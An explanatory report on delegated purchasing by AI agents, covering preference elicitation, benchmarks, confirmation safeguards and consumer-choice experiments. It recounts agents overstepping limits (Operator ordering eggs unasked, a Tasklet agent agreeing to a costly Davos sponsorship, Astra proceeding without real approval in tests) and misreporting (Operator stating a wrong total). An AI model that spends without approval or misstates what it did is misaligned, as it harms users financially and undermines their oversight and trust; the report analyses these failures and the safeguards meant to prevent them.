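# Why it is hard for an AI agent to buy things on a person's behalf: unformed preferences, vague instructions and user control

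## What an AI agent must settle before it can buy something

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching a shop or placing an order, as well as answering questions. Agents that shop reached the public in early 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, which operated a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking. OpenAI later merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, and in September 2026 Meta launched a rival, Muse. A delegated purchase is one in which an agent carries out some or all of the steps for a person.

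People have long delegated purchases to secretaries, travel agents and relatives. But even a small purchase involves many decisions, and the person delegating it usually states only a few of them. Whoever makes the purchase has to settle the rest before paying.

### One flight, from request to refund

In *Beyond the Consensus*, a talk at the AI Engineer Summit in New York, venture capital investor Grace Isford (2025) of Lux Capital described asking Operator for a Monday flight from New York to San Francisco. Isford wanted to leave after 3 p.m. but avoid rush-hour traffic, fly United, JetBlue or American, and keep a chance of an upgrade from economy. The fare had to be below $500, the seat had to be on the aisle and not too close to the toilet, and the plane had to land before midnight.

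Few customers would write an instruction this detailed, but it is still underspecified, meaning that several different purchases would satisfy it and the person would be happier with some than with others. For instance, Isford dislikes flying on the Boeing 737 MAX but had not mentioned this.

The agent then has to decide where to search. On its first attempt, Operator went to Kayak, a fare-comparison site, and found no flights. Isford noticed that it did not appear to look for United or American. The traveller never sees an option that the search misses and has no easy way of knowing that it existed. The search is also a natural time for preference elicitation, or finding out what a person wants by asking, showing options or studying past choices. Operator never asked whether Isford would set out from Manhattan, Brooklyn or somewhere else, although her starting point determines when she has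 to leave for the airport.

The next step is to compare the options. Suppose one flight costs $310 and lands at 11:40 p.m., while another costs $440 and lands at 9 p.m. Both meet the request. Many travellers could not say what the earlier landing is worth to them until they see the two fares together. Their answer is then a constructed preference, one formed while choosing rather than held beforehand. Psychologists have tested this on shoppers in some detail. Isford, however, already had a preference about the 737 MAX, so one well-aimed question would have revealed it, whereas asking what an earlier landing was worth might have produced only a guess.

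To compare options, an agent also needs facts that sellers do not always supply. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark that rates merchants' websites, opens with an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The rate page lists a nightly price and states that the price includes a mandatory charge, but it leaves out tax, so an agent can read the whole page and still not know whether the stay fits the budget.

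The choice depends on preference fit, which is how well an item matches what the person wants. Operator's second attempt, on the comparison site Skyscanner, found a flight leaving JFK at 5:30 p.m. This met Isford's request for a flight after 3 p.m., but she would have had to travel to the airport in the traffic she wanted to avoid. She also could not select her seat, and she had to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, before the search could continue.

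If the flight had suited her, the agent would have needed to know, before paying, its purchase authority, meaning how far the person would let it go towards buying without asking. Most current products rely on confirmation, in which the agent pauses for the person to approve or reject a specific action. Meta requires Muse to get the user's approval before it completes a payment, according to Excélsior's *Muse de Meta en México*. OpenAI told Travel Weekly, for *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES*, that ChatGPT agent has the user take over at sensitive steps such as payment. A traveller who finds this tedious might prefer a standing rule, a permission set in advance to "allow", "ask" or "never" for a whole class of actions, such as "Book any fare under $200 on this route". Confirmation and standing rules are both meant to prevent overreach, an agent action that goes beyond what the person asked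 for or would have allowed, as when Operator bought a user eggs without permission.

After payment, the harm from a mistake depends largely on how cheaply and completely the person can undo the purchase. Shoes can usually be returned. A cheap airline ticket is often non-refundable, and a traveller who discovers the mistake at the airport loses the day as well as the fare. The same mistake can therefore be trivial or expensive depending on what the agent is buying, and permission to buy that is sensible for groceries may be reckless for flights.

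### Demonstrations and use

Most people first see these products in a demonstration, where the presenter has advantages that a customer lacks. She can pick a task that worked in rehearsal, she already knows what she wants and so doesn't change her mind halfway through, and she loses little if the result is wrong.

Meta launched Muse in September 2026 with travel as one of its main advertised functions. Caribbean News Digital's *Meta lanza nuevo agente de IA* described how Muse connects to Duffel's systems to search for flights, make reservations and handle later changes. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* reported a demonstration with real money two months later, in which an agent built by the start-up Booked AI searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight on a major international airline within one conversation. The customer approved the specific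 flight and fare before the purchase. Mastercard's system tied that approval to the transaction, so a payment with different details would have failed, and any further purchase would have needed a new approval.

This is good evidence that a card network can hold an agent to one approved booking without giving it the card number. It is hardly evidence that the flight suited the customer's preferences, because a single success announced by the companies that supply parts of the system does not show how the customer came to choose that flight or whether a better one existed.

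Unlike most demonstrations, Isford's test failed, even though the circumstances were favorable. She chose a common route, wrote down her requirements, knew the answers to the questions Operator did not ask, and could use a useless result as material for a talk.

### Narayanan's argument

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, argued against flight-booking agents in *Princeton Researcher Arvind Narayanan on the Limitations of Agent Evals*, a January 2025 interview on the podcast Unsupervised Learning. TubeGraph's summary of the recording is machine-generated, so it is a better guide to the steps of his reasoning than to his exact words.

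In that summary, Narayanan treats flight booking as almost the worst case for a product that acts on its own. Travellers do not start with a complete list of preferences but form them as they search. They see that the cheap fare has a six-hour stop, change the date and search again, perhaps ten or fifteen times. An agent that skips these searches still needs to know the preferences they would have revealed. If it asks about everything at the start, the traveller has to answer so many questions that booking is about as frustrating as on the airline's own website. If it guesses, it will sometimes book the wrong flight, and Narayanan regards even one failure in ten attempts as intolerable when a failure means a wrong ticket or a dinner sent to the wrong address.

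Narayanan contrasts shopping agents with tools that write a research report or a first draft. An expert reading such a draft expects flaws and keeps what is useful. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a printed conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he says the difference is how serious an error would be, and that he finds deep-research tools more useful than a web agent for shopping because they do not take costly actions in the world. Ariane Gorin, who has a commercial interest in the question as Expedia's chief executive, made a similar distinction in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Expedia Says Travelers Plan With AI Agents but Book Direct* reports her view that agents are strongest in discovery, while travellers still prefer to book with brands they trust.

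Expedia counted an average of 48 flight searches before a booking, according to Quartz's *Travelers search for flights 48 times before actually booking one, Expedia says*, and a Google figure in Travel Market Report's *google consumers make 32 visits to 10 websites* also suggests many rounds of searching. Both numbers are old, and neither separates travellers who are working out what they want from those who know exactly what they want and are waiting for the price to drop. An agent could wait on behalf of the second group without asking them anything. The counts are consistent with Narayanan's first step but don't establish it, and experiments on how shoppers choose support it more strongly.

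The one-in-ten threshold is demanding once a booking takes many steps. Isford compared an agent that gets 99% of its steps right with one that gets 95% right, over fifty steps in a row. If each step succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

$$P = p^n.$$

With $n = 50$ this gives about 60.5% for the first agent and 7.7% for the second. By the same formula, an agent with 99.8% accuracy per step would still fail about one booking in ten, the rate that Narayanan rejects. Real agents sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which improves the odds. The formula also counts all failures equally, although buying a ticket for the wrong Monday and losing the fare is much worse than wasting ten minutes stuck on a calendar.

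This last step of the argument is weaker if the traveller has to confirm a flight before the agent buys it, because a wrong flight that the traveller rejects is only a bad suggestion. One wrong flight in ten might then be bearable. But the traveller now has to catch the errors, and some are hard to spot. Isford could see at a glance that 5:30 p.m. was no good, but she would have needed to look up the aircraft type to find the other problem. A person who checks every such detail is doing a good part of the agent's work.

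### What ordinary people ran into

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who had never used an AI agent try Operator and Manus, another general-purpose agent. Each person thought aloud while attempting two tasks, with 20 minutes for each. In 20 of the 62 sessions, the task was to plan a three-day holiday with flights, lodging and activities.

The results were better than the title suggests. Participants generally completed their tasks, did best on the holiday task, and mostly rated the products between good and excellent on a standard usability scale. But the researchers had chosen tasks they knew were doable, and they acknowledge that novelty may have raised the ratings. The holiday task also asked for an itinerary, so nobody was committed to a ticket.

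Fourteen of the 31 users had at least one operational error. Operator often froze without a message, and some users did not realise anything had gone wrong or assumed they were at fault. Shome and colleagues identify five barriers that go well beyond such errors: the agents behaved in ways users did not expect, presumed their trust without having earned it, supported only one style of collaboration, overwhelmed them with output, and failed to recognise their own limits.

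Several complaints about travel were that the agent knew too little about the traveller. As one participant put it, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". One man said the agent had never asked whether he wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool or the plaza. An experienced traveller got advice suited to a first trip abroad. Many people wanted to pick the flights themselves, because their criteria (air miles, number of stops, time of day) depended on one another and they could not see how to turn them into instructions.

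### What better models have fixed

The websites Operator failed on are less of an obstacle to agents now. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) introduced BookingArena, a set of booking tasks, and tested agents from 2024 and early 2025 on it, including Operator's model. Success rates were low throughout and zero on several sites. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, a benchmark published in June 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude completed 82.8% of tasks on the shopping site and 87.2% on the accommodation site, and OpenAI's agent completed 78.9% and 88.3%. Some smaller models stayed below 20% on both. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap between their results is not an exact measure of progress, but agents have clearly improved.

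An agent that scores near 90% on a benchmark may complete fewer than nine in ten bookings for a customer. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports results on 536 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, a test on live websites that includes Booking.com and Google Flights. It excludes tasks that earlier researchers had classed as impossible, tasks with outdated text, and all tasks on a site that blocked the researchers' network. These exclusions are fair for comparing models, but a traveller may need an airline whose site blocks the agent.

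AI agents seem to do worse in tests on live shopping and airline sites. The consultancy Bain tried to book with several large airlines and two online travel agencies, and counted an attempt as a success if the tool reached the payment page, even if the flight was a poor choice. No tool reached that page reliably. Some browser agents spent 10 to 20 minutes on a date picker or fare selector before giving up. In *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel*, Wright (2026) tried Muse, a much newer product, in October and found that it still got stuck on basic tasks.

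In the fullest recent trial, Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), journalists gave Muse $200 in November and asked it to buy presents for five invented relatives. It bought several, with approval for each purchase, and some arrived by the deadline. It failed three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from Ulta, a Meta partner, and bought one from Sephora instead.

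Sellers cause many of these failures, and a better model does little to prevent them. Amazon blocks outside agents. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) that it would shut out unauthorised personal agents on its own platforms and through travel agencies and aggregators. Its reasons included unintended purchases and exposed passwords. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* suspects that United also wants to keep another intermediary away from its customers. Southwest, by contrast, lets ChatGPT users see its flights. United was one of the three airlines on Isford's list, so even an agent far more capable than Operator would now have trouble with a third of her request.

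The agent must also know what the person wants. When Reuters asked for athletic shoes, Muse set itself a limit of $60 to protect the overall budget and suggested only Skechers. It offered Nike and Adidas after the journalists raised the limit, although both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60. Nobody had told Muse whether to favor one brand. Because the relatives did not exist, the test cannot show whether any of the presents would have pleased them.

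*COMPASS* (2025), a travel-planning benchmark, found a related weakness: agents reliably met hard constraints such as a budget but did poorly at finding the options that best matched the traveller's preferences within those constraints. Better models should narrow that gap, since doing so depends partly on searching more thoroughly and weighing options properly. They can also make better guesses and ask better questions. But they cannot read a preference that appears neither in the request nor in any record they can access, and an agent that is better at using the website will reach the payment page sooner with that preference still missing.

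### Buyers who know the traveller

Human assistants, however, book flights for their employers all the time, and hardly anyone complains of being asked too many questions. The assistant already knows which airline and seat the employer prefers and how early is too early. Repeat purchases are even simpler, because a person who orders the same coffee every month has already specified it. In Travel Market Report's article, travel agents agreed that top-level frequent fliers booking a specific flight with their favourite airline take far fewer steps than Google's average suggests. One agent added that good agents know which domestic routes use long-haul aircraft with roomier seats in first and business class, which the client might never have thought to ask for.

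Isford's proposed remedy follows this model. A booking agent would start with a record of her preferred airlines and her avoidance of the 737 MAX, then add what she accepts, rejects or changes in later bookings.

The objection seriously weakens Narayanan's argument as a claim about flights in general. For someone who flies the same route every other Monday, the ten or fifteen rounds of search took place long ago, and an agent with access to the results has little left to ask. The objection is much weaker for a first trip to an unfamiliar city or a present for somebody else. Human assistants also learned their employers' preferences through earlier bookings, some of which went wrong, and they have a sense of when those preferences no longer apply. If an employer mentions that her four-year-old is coming along, a good assistant stops assuming she wants the usual aisle seat and late flight,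 and calls to ask.

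## The eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought without permission

Buying a dozen eggs should be much easier to delegate than booking a flight. One carton is much like another, most shoppers already know which kind they buy, and a bad choice costs a few dollars. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler described giving Operator this errand, though he wanted it only to look for eggs, not to buy them.

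Fowler typed "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave his address. To search, Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services. He supplied them without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts. On Mercato, a grocery site, Operator found a dozen eggs for $5.99, but the order had a $20 minimum. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator instead moved to Instacart, another delivery service, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

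| Charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| One dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| **Total** | **$31.43** |

The eggs made up only 42% of the bill, though Operator did turn down an Instacart membership. It reported the purchase to Fowler afterwards, but wrongly gave the total as $19.68. Fowler guesses that Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. That may be right, although no combination of the charges above adds up to $19.68.

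OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that his case was not the only one. It had also started working on stricter confirmation requirements and on detecting ambiguous situations when Operator should ask the user.

### What the instruction left open

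"Find" is a request for information, so a reasonable default is to search, report the best offer with its full price, and stop. Operator placed an order instead. Its reading has some merit, since a person who says "find me a taxi" usually wants the taxi. Fowler had also let it fill a basket to see the final price, and many sites show that price on the same page as the order button. But these reasons only make it unclear what he wanted, and an unsure agent can report the price and let him order afterwards, with only a short delay.

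"Cheapest" could mean the price on the carton or everything Fowler would pay to get eggs to his door. Because he asked for eggs he could have delivered, the delivered total is the better default. Mercato's carton price was less than half of Instacart's, but its delivered total is unknown because Operator left the site before getting one. Reaching Mercato's order minimum would have taken four cartons, or $23.96 before fees. Those four dozen eggs would have cost less than the one dozen Operator bought if Mercato's delivery and other charges came to less than $7.47. Few people want 48 eggs, and Fowler might not have known whether he would take them to save a few dollars until he saw both totals.

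Operator could work out a full price when asked. In another of Fowler's tests, it looked for a cheaper internet plan and misread a saving of $13 a month as a price of $13 a month. Fowler noticed the mistake and asked for the total with taxes and fees. Operator then gave the correct total and also found in the fine print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

Fowler had set no deadline for the eggs, so the cheapest delivery slot was the obvious default, yet Operator paid for priority. It also added a tip, and although many customers would tip a courier, they would expect to choose the amount. Without the priority fee and the tip, the order would have cost $25.43. Operator bought one carton, which was a safe default, and ordinary white eggs suited the request for cheap ones. Because the instruction named no shop, Operator should have checked several and listed them.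 Fowler mentions only two sites, and Operator never got a total from the first to compare with the second.

### A trained habit and an enforced block

Operator should have asked before paying, however it interpreted the instruction. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests published about two weeks earlier, the company graded actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. Completing a purchase was one of the actions that required a safeguard, and OpenAI trained the model to ask first.

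OpenAI also put the requirement in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's request. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) includes an extract from a copy that Johann Rehberger obtained. Operator had to ask for final confirmation before submitting a purchase, but not before adding items to a cart, so an ordinary order had only one checkpoint.

OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, and found 13 errors. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI estimated that asking users for confirmation cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. On another set of 607 tasks, covering 20 categories of risky action, the finished model asked for confirmation in an average of 92%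 of the cases that called for it.

That leaves about one case in twelve in which it did not ask. If Operator skips each confirmation independently with probability 0.08, the chance that it skips at least one in ten is

$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 57\%.$$

The rate for purchases may be better or worse than the average, but given these figures, an unapproved order within weeks of the launch is not surprising.

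The 92% measures a tendency. At each step, Operator could click, type or message the user. Training made a message more likely when the next click would place an order, but when the model produced the click anyway, the browser carried it out. There was apparently no barrier to break on Instacart, although Fowler wrote that Operator "actively broke out of safety guardrails". The only safeguard was the model's tendency to message the user first, and this time it placed the order without doing so.

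With an enforced block, software outside the model holds the order until it has a record of the user's approval, so the model can't pay without approval even if it completely misreads the request. Mastercard's system in the Booked AI demonstration worked this way. Operator also had an enforced block, but on other sites. On email services, for example, OpenAI required "watch mode", which paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. Fowler had left his computer, so watch mode on Instacart would probably have prevented the $31.43 purchase.

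Software has to detect a purchase before it can block it. This is easy when every payment passes through a channel that the agent's developer controls. It is harder in a web browser, because the button that places the order may be labelled "Continue" and the shop may already have the customer's card details saved. The logins that let Operator see prices also let it pay. Fowler could have made a crude block himself by deleting his saved cards first.

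Asking Fowler for permission would not have been enough if Operator had given him the wrong price. Operator reported that the order came to $19.68, and Fowler might well have approved the eggs at that price and still paid $31.43.

### Confirmation rates since then

In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on its reasoning model o3. OpenAI (2025) reran the same test and reported that the new version asked for confirmation in 94% of cases, including every financial transaction. Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave 91.0% for ChatGPT agent and again 100% for financial transactions. The company called the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The same document gave 90.8% and 92.1% for the two Operator models, each a point or two below the figure OpenAI had first published, so differences of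 this size mean little.

A shopper will care most about the 100%, but how reassuring it is depends on the number of transactions tested, which OpenAI did not give in May. If the 607 tasks were spread evenly over the 20 categories, about 30 of them were financial transactions. An agent that skips a fraction $q$ of confirmations passes $n$ tests without a miss with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5%, with $n = 30$, gives

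$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%.$$

At the 95% confidence level, a perfect score on 30 tests cannot rule out that an agent pays without asking almost one time in ten.

The closest current figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports how often agents made transactions the user had not authorised during simulated office work in applications such as email, web browsing and sales. OpenAI designed the tests to make mistakes likely, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an unauthorised transaction rate of 38.0% without a written confirmation policy and 7.4% with one. Astra's rates were 6.8% and 4.3%, respectively.

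Users get the version with the policy, but the agent receives that policy as instructions, so the safeguard still depends on the agent following them. Even without the policy, Astra avoids most unauthorised transactions, and it does so much more reliably than Sol. The tests were built to provoke mistakes, so the 4.3% does not estimate how many real orders go wrong and cannot be compared with Operator's 92%.

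An agent may also ask for permission and then act without waiting for the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on simulated hacking tasks, and the model often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages. Those tasks are very different from grocery shopping, and Astra may have recognised that they were simulated. Either way, a block that stayed in place until the user actually approved would have stopped it.

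OpenAI has since added a similar block, called Auto-review, to some of its agents. A second model checks certain actions and can stop them before they happen. OpenAI tested it on dots, the always-on agents it launched in late September 2026, using examples that included spending without sufficient approval. Auto-review generally did well but was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. The second model can also misjudge a case, but an order then goes wrong only if both models do. OpenAI still warns on its help page for ChatGPT agent that its safeguards, including confirmations, do not remove all risk.

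### The Davos sponsorship

In January 2026 another agent made a far more expensive commitment. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco start-up, asked his agent one evening to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent ran on Tasklet, a product of the start-up Shortwave. While Heyneman slept, it looked up people connected with the event, texted them and talked at length with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had got him the slot, but against his original instructions it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000.

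Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000, about $4,600, just to attend.

Andrew Lee, Shortwave's chief executive, instead told CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a user gives an agent conflicting instructions. Neither article prints Heyneman's message, so we can't tell whether he had plainly ruled out paying or had also told the agent to do whatever it took. Lee has an obvious interest in blaming conflicting instructions, but he also told CBS News that agents are not yet a good way to shop.

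Fowler and Heyneman were both away when their agents committed them to spending money, and both found out afterwards. Each agent had done its task in a literal sense, since Fowler's found eggs and Heyneman's secured a slot. But Fowler had asked only for information, so placing any order was overreach. Heyneman did want his agent to negotiate and reach an agreement, but it overreached by accepting terms he could not afford.

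A block on card payments would have stopped the egg purchase but not the Davos promise, which the agent made in a conversation without needing a card. In The Star, Lee advises letting an agent draft any number of emails but not letting it send one without checking. Applied to text messages, that rule would have protected Heyneman, but the next morning he would have had a first message waiting for approval and no negotiation under way. Software that lets an agent talk freely but stops it from spending would have to recognise a financial promise in ordinary prose, which is much harder than recognising a checkout page.

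Heyneman's agent had promised nearly a thousand times Fowler's bill. Fowler's card was charged immediately, but Heyneman had not yet paid when he discovered the problem, and he ended up paying about 15% of the promised sum. Whether such a promise legally binds the user is a separate question.

### How often this happens

The egg purchase is well documented for a single incident. Fowler had the bill and the eggs, and OpenAI admitted the failure. This proves that a released agent with a confirmation safeguard could place an order nobody had approved. The Davos case shows the same problem with a different product and a much larger sum, though with less detail about what the user had asked for.

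Neither case shows how often agents make such mistakes, because that would also require knowing how many orders they placed without trouble. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates the egg purchase to 7 February 2025 and lists one report of it, Fowler's own article. Other customers may have had the same experience without reporting it. Fowler found out quickly because his credit card app sent an alert, and he could publicize the mistake in his newspaper column. Someone whose agent adds an unwanted $6 carton to the weekly shop may never notice. Large or absurd losses are also more likely to reach the news, so reported cases probably overstate what a typical mistake costs.

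OpenAI's tests do have a known number of attempts, but the company chose the tasks, and they may include too few requests like Fowler's, which began as a search and turned into an order. A better measure would be the share of an agent's real orders that the user had not approved. Only the companies have the logs needed to calculate this, and someone would still have to read the conversations and decide whether each user had asked the agent to buy the item or only to find it.

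## Experiments on how shoppers form preferences while comparing options

Fowler might not have known whether he wanted four dozen eggs until he saw how much he would save. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often form such preferences only when asked for them.

Economists traditionally assume that a shopper can rank all the options and picks the one at the top. The ranking should then be the same however someone asks about it. Slovic reviews a long series of experiments in which it was not. In one of them, he and Sarah Lichtenstein went to the floor of a Las Vegas casino and offered people pairs of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet in a typical pair gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing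 5. On average, both are worth the same:

$$\tfrac{11}{12}(12)-\tfrac{1}{12}(24)=\tfrac{2}{12}(79)-\tfrac{10}{12}(5)=9\ \text{chips}.$$

People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, about 88% put the higher price on the riskier bet, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer one. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amounts at stake when naming a price, because a price is also an amount of money, and focus more on the chance of winning when choosing.

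Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, ran their own version of the experiment, hoping to discredit the result. They added incentives and controlled for possible flaws, but still found preference reversals. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money when they were inconsistent. Frequent fliers on a familiar route have had some of that practice.

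Slovic describes another experiment that is closer to what a shopping agent does. When people were asked to choose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have picked the costlier programme. Similarly, a traveller whose agent asks "How much more would you pay to land at 9 p.m. instead of 11:40?" has to fill in a number, and she may well express a different preference than if the agent showed her both flights and asked her to choose.

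Slovic expects people to construct their preferences when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job, a home or surgery. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that consumers often lack well-defined preferences because their mental capacity is limited, so they build them using a strategy that depends on the task. A common shortcut is to pick the option that does best on the most important attribute, which avoids deciding how much of one attribute to give up for another. Shoppers don't need this shortcut when one flight is both cheaper and earlier, so construction matters most when attributes conflict. Bettman and colleagues also acknowledge that people have firm, stable preferences for some things.

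### Seeing one option or two

A shopper may also be unable to tell whether an attribute is good without something to compare it with. Hsee (1996) tested this in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* with 116 students in Chicago. The students imagined that they were music majors who planned to spend $10 to $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries (joint evaluation), while others saw only one (separate evaluation), and all of them said how much they would pay.

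Students who saw only the intact dictionary offered about $24 for it on average, and those who saw only the torn one offered about $20. Students who saw both were willing to pay more for the torn one, which had twice as many entries. The $4 gap could plausibly be chance (p = 0.1), but the shift in preference between seeing one dictionary and seeing both was much too large for that (p < 0.001).

Hsee's explanation is that most students had no idea whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. A student who saw one dictionary therefore judged it mainly by its cover. Putting the dictionaries side by side made the number of entries meaningful.

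If this is right, telling people what counts as a good value should make the reversal disappear. Hsee tried this with 202 students and two CD changers, machines that hold several discs. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%. The other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students learned that less distortion means better sound, but only some of them learned that most models range from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices that students were willing to pay:

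| Range of distortion ratings | Players seen | 5 discs, 0.003% | 20 discs, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Both | $228 | $204 |
| Not given | One | $212 | $256 |
| Given | Both | $222 | $186 |
| Given | One | $222 | $177 |

Without information about the range of typical ratings, students who saw only one player were willing to pay more for the 20-disc player, while those who compared both were willing to pay more for the 5-disc player. With that information, both groups were willing to pay more for the 5-disc player. Adding the range, which took one sentence, lowered the price students would pay for the 20-disc player by 31% when they saw it alone.

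Price can also be hard to judge in this way. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who hears that a hotel room costs $50 a night in a country whose hotel prices she does not know. She understands what $50 is but cannot tell whether it is a bargain.

The purchases in these experiments were imaginary. Hsee also never observed anyone changing their mind, because some students saw the options together and others saw an option on its own. The results show that two groups with similar tastes rank the same products differently depending on whether they see them together or separately.

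The experiments also leave open which ranking a shopper should trust. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether judging options separately or side by side is reliable at all. Seeing both dictionaries seems better, since the number of entries matters to anyone who wants to look things up. The case for comparing CD changers is less clear, because a buyer hears only one of them at home and may not be able to hear a difference that looked large in the shop.

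### When a third flight appears

Two shoppers who compare options may still disagree because their lists differ. Psychologists use the term "context effect" for cases where adding an option changes how people choose among the others. An option often gains support when it becomes the middle one of three. It can also gain support when a decoy is added, meaning an option that is worse than it in every respect but not worse than its rival in every respect. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) describes three studies that combined such effects with Hsee's method. In the first two, adding a third option changed the reversal between joint and separate evaluation. Seeing options side by side therefore does not reveal one fixed ranking either, because the ranking depends on which options are shown.

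Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference* (2008), discuss a formula for this that Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson proposed in 1993. The value $V$ of an option $x$ in a set of options $S$ is

$$V(x,S)=v(x)+\theta\,g(x,S).$$

Here $v(x)$ is the value of option $x$ to the person regardless of what else is on offer, $g(x,S)$ is the value it gains or loses by comparison with the other options in the set $S$, and $\theta$ is the weight of that comparison. If $\theta$ is zero, the set has no influence on how the person ranks the options.

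This report began with two flights, one for $310 that lands at 11:40 p.m. and one for $440 that lands at 9 p.m. Suppose the traveller values each hour of earlier arrival at $45, so that $v$ is $45 for every hour before 11:40 p.m., minus the fare. The later flight scores −310. The earlier one lands 2 hours 40 minutes sooner, which is worth $120, so it scores −320. With only these two on the screen, she slightly prefers the $310 flight.

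Now a third flight appears, costing $465 and landing at 10 p.m. It costs more and lands later than the $440 flight, so she will not buy it. It also costs more than the $310 flight, but it lands earlier. For simplicity, let $g$ be the number of flights on the list that a flight beats on both fare and landing time, and let $\theta$ be $25.

| Flight | $v$ | Score with two flights | Score with three flights |
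|---|---|---|---|
| $310, lands 11:40 p.m. | −310 | **−310** | −310 |
| $440, lands 9 p.m. | −320 | −320 | **−295** |
| $465, lands 10 p.m. | −390 | not shown | −390 |

The $440 flight now comes out $15 ahead because it is clearly better than another flight on the list. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a flight that nobody would buy can change which ticket the traveller chooses. An agent that removes obviously bad flights would lead her to the $310 ticket, while one that lists every flight would lead her to the $440 one, even though both lists would be accurate.

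The third flight might also change her mind for a better reason. If she didn't know what evening flights cost on this route, she could learn from the $465 fare that $440 is reasonable, just as students learned from the range how to read a distortion rating. An agent that sees only her final choice cannot tell whether she learned something about fares or the $440 flight just looked better by comparison.

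### Simonson's objection

Simonson, a marketing researcher who had helped to establish these effects, argued in 2008 that his field had overemphasized them. He began with a pillow that had immediately appealed to him in a shop. He thought he might have had a dormant preference for such a pillow before he saw it. He called such preferences inherent, meaning stable dispositions that a person has for a long time, even if nothing has yet tested them. They should show most clearly when people use a product, because they then have less to compare it with.

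He also argued that researchers often picked unusual tasks that were likely to produce the effect, then drew sweeping conclusions about how people choose. The CD changer study is open to this criticism, because Hsee chose distortion ratings assuming that students would not know how to judge them. Few researchers checked whether the effects lasted or survived repeated choices.

Kivetz and colleagues accept much of this but want to combine the two views. They suggest that lasting preferences are usually broad, such as a wish for a faster computer, and that people turn these into a preference for a particular processor speed when they choose. They also point out that decoys could not work on someone without any prior preferences. The traveller notices that the $440 flight beats the $465 one only because she already prefers lower fares and earlier landings.

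They also think that context effects exist outside the laboratory. They cite two analyses of store-scanner records of purchases, which found that losses weighed more heavily than equal gains. This is evidence that a reference point affects what people buy, though it does not show how much of a typical choice is constructed.

Bettman, Luce and Payne concede less in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They reply that researchers had already studied stable preferences and that such preferences are compatible with construction. They find Simonson's term "inherent" unclear and would rather study the conditions that make a preference stable. They add that construction can affect how much people enjoy a product as well as how much they expect to enjoy it.

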